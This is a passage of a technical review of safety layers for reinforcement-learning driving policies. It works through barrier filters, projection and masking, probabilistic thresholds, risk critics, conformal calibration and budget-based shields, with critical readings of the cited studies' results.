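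When several cars correct their actions at once, changes that are acceptable separately can together break a safety limit. Suppose the distance between two cars may shrink by at most 10 centimetres in a step, and each car may use 5, assuming the other carries on as predicted. Xu and colleagues show that for cars that turn, this split is exact only in continuous time, because the two movements interact over a step of finite length. Their filter fixes the direction in which both cars measure their movement before either chooses an action, and gives the larger share of the allowance to the car approaching the other.

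Two theorems show that the filter always finds a valid action and that the cars do not collide, but both rest on strict assumptions. Every car must cooperate, move exactly as the model predicts, and broadcast its state and route without delay. The proof covers only the moments when the filter runs, every 0.1 seconds. At the simulation's speed limit of 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres between runs, but the required clearance between cars is 10 centimetres. The corners of two cars could in principle touch and separate again undetected.

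In simulations of a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, Xu and colleagues' filter prevented all the collisions that unsafe learned policies would have caused. Every earlier filter they compared it with allowed collisions, lost its guarantee or braked fully far more often. On the roundabout, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than that of 1,264 recorded human drivers. The recorded traffic covered only 115 km, so this result would still be consistent with a collision every 38 km, and the argument that the filter is safe depends on the proof.

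### Small errors near the boundary

Measurement errors have a large effect because the layer is designed to satisfy its rule within a single step. In the worked example, overestimating the gap by 10 centimetres raises the permitted acceleration by 0.7 m/s². Overestimating the other car's speed by 0.1 m/s raises it by 1.5 m/s², more than doubling it. Real sensors make errors of this size, so a real layer would need an extra margin. Noisy readings would also make it alternate between braking and accelerating unless its output were smoothed.

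To include model error in the proof, designers usually add a disturbance to the model, assume a bound on its size, and require the margin to hold for the worst disturbance within that bound. As with the braking limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a larger bound covers more situations but makes the car more cautious.

### A learned model of danger

Designers of a barrier function need equations for how the car moves. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a safety layer for machines whose equations nobody has written down, such as the cooling system of a data centre. The program instead learns the effect of each action from recorded data.

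Their layer watches a measured quantity c that must stay below a limit C. For a car, c could be how far the gap falls short of some target. The layer predicts the next value with a linear model:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g·a

where a is the list of control values, such as acceleration and steering, and g lists how strongly each of them changes c. A neural network computes g from the current state. Dalal and colleagues trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, before reinforcement learning began.

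If the policy proposes action μ, the layer looks for the nearest action that keeps the prediction at or below C. Because the model is linear, the answer is a short formula, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, restate for driving:

a* = μ − λ·g, where λ = (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g), or zero if that is negative

The numerator of λ is the predicted overshoot. If there is none, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves the action in the direction that reduces c fastest, just far enough to remove the overshoot.

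Suppose C is 0, c is −0.10, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a steering angle of 3 degrees. If g is (0.04, 0.03), the predicted next value is −0.10 + 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.07, which exceeds C. Dividing 0.07 by 0.04² + 0.03² gives λ = 28, so the layer subtracts λg, or 1.12 m/s² from the acceleration and 0.84 degrees from the steering angle. The car then accelerates at 0.88 m/s² and steers at 2.16 degrees, and the predicted value is exactly 0.

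Which action is "nearest" depends on the units. If the program measured steering in radians, the same 3 degrees would be 0.05, and the formula would put almost the whole correction into the steering. The designer therefore has to decide how much steering counts as equal to a given amount of braking. Xu and colleagues treat a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration as equal to a change of 0.32 radians per second in steering rate.

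Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training in their simulated tasks, where the program had to keep an object inside a bounded region. None of the tasks involved driving. They set the distance limit slightly above zero because a moving object cannot stop instantly. They also assume that a valid correction exists and that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. With one car close ahead and another close behind, the formula would correct for only one of them.

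### Why a learned model removes the proof

The correction puts the predicted value exactly on the limit, so any underestimate puts the true value over it. If underestimates and overestimates are equally common, about half of all corrected actions will slightly exceed the limit. A designer who knew the largest possible error could lower C by that amount and restore the guarantee for the next step. But training only makes the average squared error small on the recorded data. It doesn't bound the error in a new state, and a trained policy soon reaches states that random actions rarely visit. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class the method as probabilistic and exclude it from those they call provably safe.

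Zhang and colleagues tested the layer and four other safe-learning methods on two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a small race car had to stay below 1.5 m/s. With the layer, it exceeded the limit on an average of 76 steps per episode, out of a maximum of 500. Their own method did best, with 5 such steps, while an ordinary learned policy exceeded the limit at nearly every step. In the second task, a car drove through dense traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. With the layer, it reached its destination in 73% of episodes but spent 13 steps per episode colliding or off the road. Their own method had the same success rate with 4 such steps.

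Zhang and colleagues attribute the layer's poor performance to errors in the linear model and to looking only one step ahead. Both explanations are plausible, but their test also departed from the original design in two ways. First, they used a signal that is 0 when the car is safe and 1 when it is not, whereas Dalal and colleagues used quantities that change smoothly, such as distance. A yes-or-no signal gives no warning as danger approaches, and a linear model fits its sudden jump poorly. Second, they trained the model at the same time as the policy instead of beforehand. The results show that the layer works badly with a yes-or-no signal, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform with a measured gap.

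### Replacement, projection and masking compared

In a survey released as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of intervention on two standard control problems, neither of which involves driving. In one, the program balances a pendulum upright. In the other, it keeps a four-rotor drone hovering at a fixed point while small random forces push it. The drone can move only within a vertical plane.

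In the experiments, all three types of layer used the same set of safe states for each problem, so they differed only in how they changed an unsafe action. The replacement layer picked a safe action at random. The experiments covered five training setups, each run with ten random seeds: DQN, PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, and two other algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC.

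No policy with a layer left the safe set during or after training, as expected from the proofs. The table gives results for the trained drone policies in four of the setups. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Setup | Violation rate without a layer | Reward: replacement | Reward: projection | Reward: masking | Intervention rate: replacement | Intervention rate: projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
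| PPO, continuous | 94% | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | 0% | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | 2% | 46% |
| TD3 | 95% | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 12% | 26% |
| DQN | 20% | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 | 0% | 12% |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and intervened on 5% of steps, while projection scored −0.20 and intervened on 52%. Over all five setups, replacement averaged −0.18 and intervened on 8% of steps, while projection averaged −0.24 and intervened on 37%. Masking has no comparable intervention rate because the policy never proposes an unsafe action. In the four setups of the table, masking and projection have the same average reward.

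The ranking varies, however. Projection was best with continuous PPO and masking was best with TD3, but many of the differences are no larger than the variation between episodes. On the pendulum, the three types of layer scored almost the same. All these policies learned without a penalty for triggering the layer, and adding one changes the comparison.

Projection probably intervenes so often because it moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. If the policy proposes several unsafe actions in a row, very few safe actions soon remain. Rounding errors can then make the program report that no safe action exists, so Krasowski and colleagues had to keep a backup controller ready. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function, and suggest aiming for a point slightly inside the safe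 set instead of its edge.

I would not apply this ranking to cars without further tests. The drone has a fixed target and nothing else moves around it, so a random safe action does little harm. On a motorway, such an action could suddenly change the car's speed in front of another driver. Replacement layers for cars usually brake instead, and the benchmark's reward doesn't count the risk that hard braking creates for the car behind. The reward therefore barely reflects projection's main advantage, which is that it changes the action only slightly.

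The evidence from driving is mixed. In an adaptive cruise control study that Krasowski and colleagues cite, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. On recordings of German motorways, agents reached more of their goals with Wang's projection layer than with the earlier masking layer, which allowed only three manoeuvres. Xu and colleagues found that their projection filter needed full braking much less often than earlier filters that kept their guarantee. The filter also removes the main technical objection to projection because it can always fall back on braking that it has already checked.

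## Thresholds on the probability of a collision

At city junctions, the masking layer of Krasowski and colleagues kept the car out of any space another vehicle could physically reach, and the car reached only 25% to 30% of its goals. A layer that estimates the probability of a collision can let the car go when the risk is small. The threshold is then a probability, and the estimate compared with it can come from an explicit model of traffic or from a network trained on past drives.

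### Risk computed from a traffic model

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) models a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. A pedestrian may be crossing, and another car may come from either side. The ego vehicle chooses among accelerations of −4, −2, 0 and +2 m/s². Its probability of completing the turn without a collision must exceed 0.9999.

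A model checker is a program that works out whether a model meets a requirement, or how probably it does. Here the model is a grid of states, with positions 2 metres apart and vehicle speeds 2 m/s apart, plus the probability of each possible next state. For every state s and action a, the checker computes the highest achievable probability of finishing the turn safely:

P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × max P(s′, a′)

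The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The calculation starts with a probability of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and repeats until the values converge. A collision ends the drive, so the value of a collision state stays at 0.

Suppose the ego vehicle could pull out in front of an approaching car. If the other driver yields, the turn will certainly end safely. If the driver doesn't yield, the ego vehicle can still finish safely with probability 0.9995. With a 10% chance that the driver doesn't yield, P = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9995 = 0.99995, so the layer allows the action. With a 30% chance, P = 0.99985, and the layer removes it.

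The policy, a DQN agent, chooses only among the allowed actions during and after training, a technique called action masking. If no action is allowed, the car takes the one with the highest P. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of steps to complete the turn, from 10,000 simulations.

| Other road users | Hand-written rules | Learned policy alone | Learned policy with masking |
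| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pedestrian | 0.05%, 42 steps | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0, 17 steps |
| One car | 2.18%, 27 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0, 22 steps |
| Both | 3.62%, 42 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps | 0, 28 steps |

The masked policy was faster than the hand-written rules in every scenario. An agent that chose at random among the allowed actions also had no collisions, so the mask alone was enough to keep the car safe, but this agent took 76 to 87 steps. When Bouton and colleagues instead raised the collision penalty to 5 points for the unmasked policy, the car never left its starting position.

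Zero collisions in 10,000 simulations is consistent, by the rule of three, with a true rate of up to 3 in 10,000, so it does not confirm the stated level of 1 in 10,000. That level depends on the traffic model, in which the other driver always yields to a crossing pedestrian and otherwise follows simple rules, with random changes in acceleration of up to 1 m/s². The ego vehicle also knows which way the other car will turn. The simulated road users follow the same model, so the test is a check on the calculation but not on whether real people drive like this.

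Even if the model is accurate, the threshold does not quite guarantee the stated level of safety. P(s, a) assumes that the car takes the safest action at every later step, but the learned policy may take any allowed action, so each step can add as much as 1 in 10,000 to the risk. Over the 22 steps of the average turn with one other car, the threshold guarantees only that the collision rate is at most about 0.2%. One way to limit this build-up is a cumulative safety budget, which the next section covers.

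The grid also grows quickly, from about 190,000 combinations of states if the checker treats the pedestrian and the other car as separate problems to about 23 million if it treats them together. Bouton and colleagues solved the two problems separately and allowed only actions that passed both checks. But an action can pass one check because the car could still brake for the pedestrian, and the other because it could still accelerate away from the other car, even though it cannot do both. If no action passes both checks, the car brakes hard, which they consider always safe in this scenario, though it would not be safe in the path of a lorry.

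### A critic that learns the risk

City traffic has too many possible states to list in a grid, so other designs learn the risk from experience. In an early example, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2016) trained a network on a human instructor's labels to classify images from a racing game as safe or unsafe. When the network classified an image as unsafe, a previously trained safe policy steered until the danger had passed.

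Later designs replace the yes-or-no label with a number. A risk critic is a network that estimates the future cost of collisions and other violations if the car takes a given action. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, describe such a system from the self-driving company Nuro. An imitation-trained network proposes several candidate paths, and hand-written planning code can add more. The system then applies this rule:

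- The critic estimates the risk of every candidate.
- If at least one estimate is at or below the threshold, a task policy, trained to make progress, chooses among the candidates that pass.
- If none passes, a recovery policy, trained only to minimise risk, chooses from the whole list.

The task policy takes over again as soon as a candidate path passes. To avoid abrupt changes near the threshold, the system also divides each candidate's estimated task value by a number that grows with its risk, so it is less likely to choose risky paths even before the threshold excludes them.

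Booher and colleagues tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. CIMRL had collisions in 16.8% of scenes, compared with 41.3% for the imitation-trained network alone and 18.0% for a standard reinforcement-learning policy. It left the road in 21.7% of scenes, more often than the imitation-trained network (14.2%) but less often than the standard policy (24.7%). The researchers attribute the high collision and off-road rates to the network that proposes the paths, whose small heading errors build up until its targets lie off the road. CIMRL's small advantage over the standard policy is hard to interpret, because that policy did not choose from candidate paths. The paper does not test CIMRL without the threshold, which would have isolated the threshold's effect.

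Nuro's own test used 30,000 difficult scenes. The results appear to be relative to the imitation-trained policy, which scores 100 on both measures.

| Method | Collisions | Getting stuck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation alone | 100 | 100 |
| CIMRL with learned candidates | 82 | 55 |
| CIMRL with hand-written candidates added | 88 | 17 |

At least four-fifths of the collisions remained. The other vehicles could not react to the ego vehicle, so some of these collisions would not happen in real traffic. Booher and colleagues label this test "real world", but it took place in simulation. They write that the test made them confident enough to run the policies on public roads, but they give no crash or intervention counts from those roads.

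The recovery policy can only choose from the proposed candidates, and nothing in the design ensures that any of them avoids a collision. The critic and the policies also share the part of the network that encodes the scene. If the encoding leaves out a cyclist, the policy can propose a path through the cyclist and the critic can rate it as safe. The paper refers to "safety guarantees", but it puts no bound on the critic's errors, so its only evidence of safety is the measured crash rates.

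### Missed crashes, false alarms and late warnings

Recall is the share of crashes for which a monitor raises an alarm beforehand. Precision is the share of alarms that a crash would follow if nobody intervened. A correct alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors DQN agents using only their estimates of the long-run reward for each action. It rounds these estimates and groups states whose rounded values match, which reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups in the highway task. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability of a crash from the groups the car has visited so far. The alarm goes off when the upper end of a 95% interval around that estimate reaches 50%.

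The highway task ran in highway-env, with three lanes and drives of up to 30 steps. Of 1,000 test drives, 59 ended in a crash, and SMARLA predicted 40 of them, a recall of 68%. It also raised false alarms in 46 safe drives, so just under half of its alarms were correct.

Zolfagharian and colleagues report precision and recall of about 97%. Each figure averages the score for crashes and the score for safe drives, weighted by the number of each, and 941 of the 1,000 drives were safe. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore have a recall of 94%. They also scored the prediction at a fixed step, whereas a safety layer would act on the first alarm.

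Precision also depends on how often the policy crashes. If a better policy crashed in one drive out of 10,000 and the monitor kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 720 would be correct, so nearly all the monitor's interventions would be unnecessary.

The correct alarms came on average 3 steps before the crash, and sometimes only 1, which is 3 seconds and 1 second at the simulator's default of one step per second. By the formula for required deceleration, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 1 second of warning at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 2 seconds at 20 m/s, plus any delay in the brakes. The average warning is long enough at both speeds, but the shortest is too short at 20 m/s and leaves no time for brake delay at 10 m/s. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every drive continue to its end, so they did not test whether intervening would have prevented the crashes.

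In the highway task, triggering on the upper end of the interval produced 46 false alarms, triggering on the estimate itself produced 40, and triggering on the lower end produced 38. The average warning was about 3 steps in all three cases. The interval measures how closely the trees agree rather than how accurate they are. Its width is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of trees, so adding trees makes it narrower without adding any data about crashes.

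A deeper limitation is that the monitor depends on the agent's own value estimates. If the agent assigns a high value to a dangerous manoeuvre, its values may look the same as those in a safe drive. This may explain some of the 19 crashes the monitor missed.

### A small change in the threshold

*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how the threshold affects a planner trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The planner proposes a movement for the next half second, and a critic scores the danger of a collision within a short horizon, such as 2.5 seconds. If the score exceeds the threshold, the planner tries again, up to five times, taking the rejected proposals into account. The table gives the results in Waymax, with progress measured relative to the human driver in the recording.

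| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Average warning | Collision rate | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 3.7 s | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 2.1 s | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 1 s | 2.00% | 94.7% |
| No correction | – | – | – | 2.20% | 95.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, most alarms are correct, but the critic misses more than two-thirds of collisions and leaves little time to avoid the rest. At 0.70, it detects nearly all collisions, but the car makes over a sixth less progress than at 0.75. Guo and colleagues chose 0.75, which is reasonable, although performance changes so sharply around this value that a small drift in the critic's scores could make 0.75 a poor choice.

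The fallback matters as much as the test that triggers it. When the planner drew another movement from its original distribution, without taking the rejected proposals into account, the collision rate fell only to 2.09%. The new proposals tended to resemble the rejected ones.

The number of false alarms per hour is a more relevant measure for passengers. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors on recorded drives, with no learned policy controlling a car. The best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a planned path led to a collision when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. The recordings lasted only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure the monitor's performance at a tolerable rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

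### Why a predicted 1% need not mean one crash in a hundred

A risk estimate is calibrated if events forecast with probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*). Training a network does not ensure that its estimates are calibrated.

Lowering the threshold on Guo and colleagues' critic from 0.75 to 0.70, for example, added many alarms but few correct ones. If both thresholds were tested on the same drives, the precision and recall figures imply that a collision followed only about 6% of the scores between 0.70 and 0.75. A designer who read such a score as a 70% risk would overestimate the risk more than tenfold. The critic can still be useful because higher scores do indicate more danger, but designers have to tune its threshold and can't simply set it to the level of risk they would accept.

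The critics in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) estimate a discounted probability instead of the plain probability of a crash, giving less weight to violations further in the future. With a discount of 0.9 per step, for example, a certain collision 20 steps away counts as 0.12, so a threshold of 0.2 would let the car continue towards it. The framework uses the higher of its two critics' estimates, which makes underestimates less likely but does not make the result a calibrated probability.

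A critic's collision estimates also depend on its training data. If extra dangerous scenes were added, the critic learns how often cars crash in that mixture rather than on the road. Its estimates are for the policy that produced the data and may be wrong once that policy is retrained.

In traffic unlike its training data, the network still outputs a probability, which may be close to zero. Mao and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated racing car and small physical cars that drive using camera images. Their system predicts future camera images and classifies them as safe or unsafe. The further ahead it predicts, the more the predicted images differ from its training data and the less reliable its risk estimates become. They reduced the problem by adjusting the network to the new images while the system was running, without human labels.

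Checking calibration takes a lot of data when the risk is small. In 1,000 situations with a true risk of 1%, the expected number of crashes is 10, but anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. A check of the same quality at 0.01%, the level that Bouton and colleagues specified, needs 100,000 situations. Even a calibrated monitor may not be useful. If 1% of drives end in a crash, a monitor that assigns a risk of 1% to every drive is perfectly calibrated but does not separate dangerous drives from safe ones.

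### Cut-offs from held-out data

Conformal calibration does not require accurate probabilities. The designer chooses a cut-off that gives an acceptable error rate on labelled examples held out from training.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied this to a network that evaluates a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision, and the monitor should miss at most 10% of unsafe paths. They tested it in the simulator CARLA with SimLingo, a planner not trained by reinforcement learning.

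In its simplest form, the method needs only the network's risk scores for held-out unsafe examples, of which Marques and colleagues had 856 for the final calibration step. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and raises an alarm whenever a new score is at least as high as the 85th. If a new example is unsafe and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 857 places in the combined ranking. The method misses it only if it takes one of the lowest 85 places, which has a probability of 85/857, or 9.9%.

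This argument works no matter how poor the network is, because a poor network only causes more false alarms. But it requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. In practice, new traffic has to resemble the old traffic.

The evaluation scenarios differed from those used for calibration, so the version with a single cut-off for unsafe paths caught only 77.5% or 80.5% of them, depending on the network, instead of 90%. The full method adjusts the cut-off to each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration examples. It caught 89.6% and 88.4%, while the same networks without calibration caught 4.6% and 39.1%.

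Marques and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold in their experiment and that the results are sensitive to the method's settings. Their 40,455 images also came from only 90 drives in 30 scenarios, so the images are far from independent. The figures near 90% are therefore better evidence about these scenarios than about new ones.

The drawback was false alarms on 51.8% of safe images with one network and 44.5% with the other, so a car that braked at every alarm would make little progress. With the first network, about three-quarters of all alarms were false.

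Guaranteeing a lower miss rate requires more unsafe examples. A guarantee of 0.1% requires at least 999, because with fewer, the only cut-off that satisfies the formula always raises an alarm. The guarantee limits the share of unsafe paths that go undetected, but the crash rate also depends on how often the planner proposes unsafe paths and whether the fallback avoids the collision. *SafePath* (2025) uses a conformal cut-off for paths planned by a large language model, and its fallback is to ask a human to intervene.

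### A calibrated distance

A conformal cut-off can also be a distance. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) calibrated the predicted clearance between the ego vehicle and other road users over the next 4 seconds. They used a rule-based planner and recorded drives from three cities.

The layer certifies a new path only if the predicted clearance, minus a correction, is at least the required buffer. The correction was 1.43 metres, the 136th-smallest of the errors by which the prediction overestimated the actual clearance on 150 drives. With a buffer of zero, 68.7% of paths passed. Predicting many possible futures and averaging the worst 10% reduced the correction to 3 centimetres, and 87.3% of paths passed. On 150 other drives, the actual clearance was at least the certified minimum in 93% to 97% of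 cases, above the target of 90%.

By their theorem, the probability that the layer certifies a path and the clearance then falls below the buffer is at most 10% for a new drive from the same population. This is weaker than a guarantee that 90% of certified paths are safe. If the layer certified only 20% of paths, half of those could be unsafe and the bound would still hold. In the test, the layer wrongly certified one to three of the 150 paths.

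The guarantee also holds only on average across the three cities. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the simple prediction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. These values are uncertain because each city had only 50 calibration drives, but a car calibrated in Pittsburgh would probably have too small a margin in Singapore.

According to *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), traffic on the road rarely matches the training data, and conformal guarantees fail when the two differ. Robust versions allow for some change, but only up to a limit fixed in advance. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) explains that this limit must be smaller than the permitted error rate, so a stricter safety target tolerates less change. *Safe Control using Learned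 Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold during operation in response to observed errors. Such methods control the average error rate over a long run, so they can't rule out a crash caused by a single early error.

The layer can itself cause the change, because once it overrides the policy, the car reaches situations that the policy alone would not have reached, and the calibration data may no longer represent them. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* (2025) acknowledges this problem for controllers that switch to a safe fallback. Chang and Ahmed also tested a version of their layer that could change the planner's choices in 50 simulated scenarios. It kept the original path 93% of the time and left the collision score unchanged, but it used an uncalibrated threshold of zero, and they claim no guarantee for it. To extend the guarantee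 to a car that the layer helps to control, they would have to calibrate the planner and the layer together on complete drives.

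## Thresholds that move: the safety-budget shield

Bouton and colleagues' layer limits the risk of each step, but the small risks it permits can add up over a drive. A safety budget limits the total risk instead. Tomashevskiy's Constraint Projection Safety Shield turns such a budget into a threshold for each control step (*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, May 2026). The threshold changes during the drive, depending on the traffic and how much of the budget is left.

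### From a budget to a limit per step

Each action has a cost, a number that is never negative and grows as the car gets closer to danger. On a motorway the cost depends on the distance to nearby vehicles, and on a racetrack it depends on the road edge and the sharpness of the bend. Standard training methods keep only the average total cost per drive within a budget, so a policy could meet a budget of 10 with a total cost of zero on nine drives and 100 on the tenth. The shield applies the budget to each drive.

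Suppose a drive has T steps, and R is the budget left before step t, counting from zero. The limit for that step is

limit = g × R / (T − t)

where g is at most 1 and gets smaller when traffic is dense or its density has just changed. If the proposed action's cost is within the limit, the car executes it. Otherwise the shield substitutes the available action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to something.

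With a budget of 10 over 100 steps and g = 1, the first limit is 10/100 = 0.1. If the car has used half the budget after 20 steps, 5 is left for the remaining 80, and the limit falls to 5/80 = 0.0625. In dense traffic with g = 0.8, the limit at that same point would be 0.05.

If every executed action meets its limit, the total used cannot exceed the budget, which can be shown by induction. The remaining budget R starts at B, which is not negative. If R is not negative before step t, the action uses at most R/(T − t), which is at most R because at least one step remains, so R is still not negative afterwards. After the last step, the total used is B − R, which is therefore at most B.

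Tomashevskiy instead proves the bound by adding up the limits and assuming that the total is no more than the budget. The rule can violate that assumption. If the car uses none of the budget, the limits are 10/100, 10/99 and so on up to 10/1, which add up to about 52. The bound still holds, because the induction doesn't need the assumption.

An action that uses at most R/(T − t) of the budget leaves at least that much per step for the rest of the drive. So as long as every action meets its limit, the budget part of the limit never falls. In the example, a car that obeyed its limits could have used at most 2 after 20 steps, not 5. The limit can drop to 0.0625 only after the shield has failed to enforce a limit. If the car exceeds the whole budget, no action can meet the limit, and the fallback drives the rest of the way.

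Unused budget makes the shield more permissive. If the car in the example uses none of its budget, its limit in light traffic is 0.2 after 50 steps, 1 after 90 steps and 10 at the last step. This increase is hard to justify on safety grounds, since an uneventful drive doesn't make a close pass at the end any less dangerous. Capping the limit at its starting value would solve the problem, but the budget would then act as a fixed threshold until something went wrong, and only the traffic factor would still adapt.

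### Four tasks, four kinds of traffic

Tomashevskiy tested the shield in highway-env, the simulator Mirzarazi had used to test fixed distances. The same DQN policy drove with and without the shield in four tasks, each with four traffic regimes ranging from stationary to highly changeable. The table gives the mean collision rate over the regimes.

| Task | Without shield | With shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
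| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Motorway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
| Junction | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |
| Mean | 0.0822 | 0.0069 |

That is a reduction of about 92%. Averaging the detailed results by regime puts the shield's lowest collision rate, 0.15%, in stationary traffic. The rate was 1.0% to 1.3% in the two most changeable regimes, so the adaptation did not fully keep up with the changes it was designed for.

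The paper gives no budget values, intervention rates or episode counts. Without an intervention rate, nobody can apply its third theorem, which limits the driving reward lost to the shield in proportion to how often the shield intervenes. The theorem also assumes that drives with and without the shield earn the same reward at every step where the shield doesn't intervene. But a single intervention can change the car's position, and therefore its reward, for the rest of the drive.

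The shield reduced collisions but let the car come closer to other vehicles. In the paper's main comparison, the minimum distance fell from 25.4 to 19.8 in merging, from 13.9 to 11.5 on the motorway, from 6.4 to 4.1 at the junction and from 5.6 to 4.5 on the racetrack. Tomashevskiy attributes this to the shield blocking only actions that fail the test, without trying to maximise spacing. For example, a car can pass close to another safely if their speeds match. Braking for the car in front may also have reduced the minimum distance by letting the car behind come closer, because the measure counts the nearest vehicle in any direction.

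However, these distances deserve little weight. The main text reports them for the "average" regime, but the appendix lists the same numbers under "high". The appendix also has an exception, the junction in stationary traffic, where the distance was larger with the shield. More seriously, the merging distances without the shield in three regimes are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41, while the collision rates for the same regimes are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254. The two measures also have identical standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, which makes the exact collision rates less trustworthy too. Other researchers can check using the paper's code for regenerating its tables.

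### Is a moving threshold better than a fixed one?

Those tests compare the shield only with no shield, so they cannot show whether moving the threshold helped. Two related studies by the same author include a fixed threshold.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) combines the remaining-budget rule with forecasts of traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise. It also tightens the limits when conditions are changing faster than the system has recently handled. In a merging task with strong changes, the average number of steps with a safety violation was 165 without constraints, 4.8 with fixed constraints and 1.6 with adaptive ones. Fixed constraints therefore removed 97% of the violations, and adaptation removed about two-thirds of the rest while lowering the reward by a further 8%. The adaptive program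 read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage that a real car would lack.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, September 2026) instead infers the conditions from the start of each drive. The layer cautiously predicts the clearance over at least ten steps, tests candidate action sequences, and rejects any that could leave too little room under plausible traffic conditions. The table shows how each component affects merging in changeable traffic, averaged over DQN and PPO policies.

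| Layer | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.5% | 19.4 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.7% | 27.5 |
| Adapted to inferred conditions | 2.7% | 16.3 |
| Forecast added | 2.0% | 15.8 |
| Calibrated uncertainty added | 0.2% | 13.8 |

The fixed constraint kept the car furthest from other vehicles, yet it led to over 30 times as many collisions as the full method. This supports the idea that when the car is close matters more than how close it gets. A better-chosen fixed constraint might have narrowed the gap.

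If the forecast range misses the true conditions with probability at most α, and each clearance estimate is too high with probability at most q, the study guarantees that the chance of a violation within n steps is at most α + nq. With α = 5%, q = 1% and n = 10, the bound is 15%. The bounds for successive blocks of ten steps add up, so after 70 steps the total exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A useful bound for a long drive would need far smaller error rates, and checking them would take a lot of data.

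### Why collisions remain

The budget theorem bounds the sum of proximity costs, not the number of collisions. If a collision has a cost of 1, the limit of 0.1 at the start of the example drive rules it out. But if the car has incurred no cost after 90 steps, the limit has reached 1, and an action that leads to a collision passes the test in light traffic. The theorem still holds because the total cost is well below 10.

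The shield also has to estimate an action's cost before the car executes it. The true cost depends on what other drivers do next, so an action with a low estimated cost can turn out to have a high one if a nearby car swerves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the technique, lists the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when, as the main downside of shielding.

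Finally, the theorem assumes a feasible fallback, meaning that in every state the car encounters, some available action has a cost within the limit. Layers with verified escape manoeuvres check a fallback in advance, but Tomashevskiy's shield only picks the least risky action available, which may still exceed the limit. In highway-env, even the "slower" action cannot stop the car.

### A supervisor with no safe option

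*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how often this assumption can fail. Its controller adapts a car's driving to a passenger's preferences for speed, smoothness and avoiding motion sickness. The controller is a conventional planner, not a reinforcement-learning policy, and the passengers are simulated. The planner's objective adapts, while a separate safety supervisor applies the same rules throughout.

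Every 0.25 seconds, the supervisor checks that the next 1.5 seconds of the plan keep the car on the road and outside a safety zone around every other vehicle's predicted position. If the plan fails, the supervisor tests a fixed list of steering and acceleration commands and chooses the acceptable one that changes speed and heading least. If none is acceptable, it chooses the command that delays the predicted violation longest.

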